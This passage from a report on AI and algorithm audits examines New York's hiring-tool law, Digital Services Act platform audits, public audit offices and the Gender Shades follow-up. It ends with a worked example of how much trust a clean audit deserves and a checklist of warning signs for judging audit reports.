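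The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money, staff and a new analytics division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Stricter enforcement could get more employers to publish their audits, but it won't fix the law's definition or add a minimum standard.

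### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires audits of online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors check dozens of duties, such as protecting children and explaining how the service recommends content. A service that gets less than a positive opinion must publish its response to the auditors' recommendations, but it can decline to follow them if it gives reasons.

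Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 Digital Services Act audits. Only Wikipedia's audit contained no negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second year of audits. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. One failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, so a service can receive one despite meeting most of its duties. KPMG found that 79% of the conclusions on individual duties were positive, up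 from 72%, and that negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

The improvement may mean that platforms fixed problems. But the second year also included new platforms, and auditors could have become more lenient or withheld more conclusions. KPMG was one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the more favourable explanation.

The duty to assess and reduce risks to society has no settled criteria, and auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process. For instance, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Several auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do these assessments, but didn't judge whether any feature launched that year had needed one. The equivalent at Norvale would be checking that a procedure for model updates exists, but not whether anyone tested the March update.

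*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Platforms may not show personalised advertising to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditor took this to refer to the age users give, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditor wrote that the company sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure or method. Meta and YouTube both passed. TikTok's auditor admitted it lacked the evidence to confirm that controls over recommendations had worked all year, and TikTok got a worse result.

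Auditors have a reason to be vague when they see clients do better with vague claims than with admitted gaps. But four reports are a small sample, and the researchers saw only the public versions. The confidential annexes may describe better tests.

Platforms sometimes define the benchmarks they are audited against. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from a research group at the University of Amsterdam, counts these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the audit reports. Readers can at least criticise a benchmark that the report reveals. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms on their duty to let influencers label advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour.

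The audit of X, formerly Twitter, shows that a critical report may achieve little. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative conclusions on the duty to manage risks to society. In one case, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO. An industry group whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is already investigating, and BDO did so.

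Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audits. X replaced an auditor who had reached unwelcome conclusions with one who reached no conclusions on the same duties. X may have had other reasons to switch, and some EU audit rules require auditor rotation. The auditors' policy also removes outside scrutiny from the duties that worry the Commission most.

The third round of reports appeared in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but only the Commission can compel Pornhub to change.

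These audits will soon cover a frontier developer. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The criteria concern harms such as illegal content, so an auditor could approve ChatGPT without checking whether OpenAI's agents might break into another company.

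### Lessons for power grids and hospitals

Several of the problems in these two regimes would also affect infrastructure. If Norvale could decide whether its adviser counts as a safety component, some grid companies would decide that theirs doesn't, and an outsider couldn't tell an exempt system from an unaudited one. A public register of systems, including those that companies consider exempt, would solve much of this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting reports centrally and banning the overwriting of old ones. Both measures would be just as useful for grids if the regulator held the confidential parts.

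The results themselves don't transfer to infrastructure. A hiring tool makes thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can find a bias by counting outcomes. The worst failures of a grid system are rare, so its auditor needs simulations and drills, which neither regime has tried. Neither regime requires a clean report before launch, so their record can't show whether such a rule would work. Infrastructure regulators may also have their own engineers and inspectors, which the New York agency lacked for hiring tools. They could do better or fail for different reasons.

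### Public audit offices

Government bodies neither choose nor pay the public audit office that examines them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies against criteria it had published the year before. Only three met all the basic requirements. One of the other six was a police system that predicts where crimes are likely, and the police had not checked it for bias.

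More recent audits in New York found similar gaps. In 2025 the State Comptroller reported that none of the state agencies his office examined had regularly audited their AI systems for accuracy or bias, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. The motor vehicle department had exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI policy. BABL AI sells audits of this kind and so benefits from such findings, but the Comptroller who made them does not.

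Public auditors also return to see what has changed. In 2023 the Comptroller criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had set up a steering committee and started assessing risks, but it still had no complete list of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. A new office to evaluate these tools was due by June. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more.

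Public audit offices can usually only recommend changes, and they rarely have authority over private companies. If Norvale is privately owned, a public auditor may never enter its control room, but could audit the energy regulator and check whether officials act on the reports they receive. The Comptroller's review of the hiring law took this approach and revealed more about enforcement than the employers' own audits could have.

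### Whether published audits change behaviour

The best-known test of a published AI audit concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru named three companies whose products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first audit had left out. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women:

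| Company | First audit | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies reduced their error rates within months, while the other two still had high error rates. This suggests that public criticism helped, but the researchers had not chosen the companies at random, and Microsoft may already have been working on the problem. The researchers also used the same photographs in both tests, so part of the improvement might not extend to other faces.

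The companies in *Gender Shades* had competitors, and their errors were embarrassing and easy to understand. Norvale's customers can't switch to another grid, so bad publicity would hurt it less. The pollution experiment in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants cut their pollution under threat of closure, is probably a closer comparison. X and Pornhub, by contrast, felt able to reject their auditors' recommendations.

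### Clean reports and unearned trust

An audit can do harm if people trust a clean report more than it deserves. Gerchick and colleagues found that one hiring tool's audit marked every result green although it used only test data. Another auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published report in which it failed a tool.

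The German certification body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants, which carried the CE mark.

How much trust a clean report deserves depends on how many dangerous systems the audit catches. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems used in power grids are dangerous, and an audit catches 30% of those and never fails a safe one. It catches six and gives clean reports to the other 94, of which 14 are dangerous. A system with a clean report then has about a 15% chance of being dangerous, only a little below the original 20%. If the audit caught 90% of dangerous systems, the chance would fall to about 2%. A hospital that cancelled its backup generator because of a clean report from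 the weaker audit would be worse off than if there had been no audit.

Even a weak audit can find real faults, as this one found six. Whether it is worse than no audit, as some people conclude, depends on how readers respond to it. Auditors can reduce the risk that a weak audit does harm by stating what their tests would probably have missed. Norvale's customers need to know that as much as the verdict.

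### How to judge an audit report

Each of these warning signs is a good reason to ask for more information, though none proves that a system is unsafe or an auditor dishonest.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives no thresholds | The auditor approved whatever the company already does | The criteria, who wrote them, and when |
| The scope leaves out difficult conditions | The system may fail when people need it most | Results for those conditions, or the reason for leaving them out |
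| There is one average for all conditions | Many easy cases may hide a few bad ones | Separate results, with the number of tests behind each |
| The auditor found no failures in a small number of tests | The auditor had little chance of finding a rare fault | The highest failure rate that the tests can't rule out |
| The report doesn't mention refused requests | The company may have chosen the evidence | A list of what the auditor asked for and received |
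| The auditor gives no conclusion on an important point | Evidence was missing, or the auditor feared contradicting a regulator | The reason, and who will now examine the point |
| Redactions have no explanation | They may protect a secret or hide a bad result | The ground for each cut, and whether the regulator has the full text |
| The auditor hopes for more work from the company | The auditor has a reason to be lenient | Fees, other contracts and personal ties |
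| The company changed auditors after a critical report | It may be normal rotation, or a search for a kinder auditor | The earlier report, and both sides' reasons for the change |
| The system has changed since the audit | Some findings may no longer apply | The version tested, and any tests since the change |
| Recommendations have no dates | The company may not have fixed anything | The correction plan and the re-test results |
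| An advertisement says only that the system "passed" | The company may be stretching a narrow finding | The full finding, including its limits |
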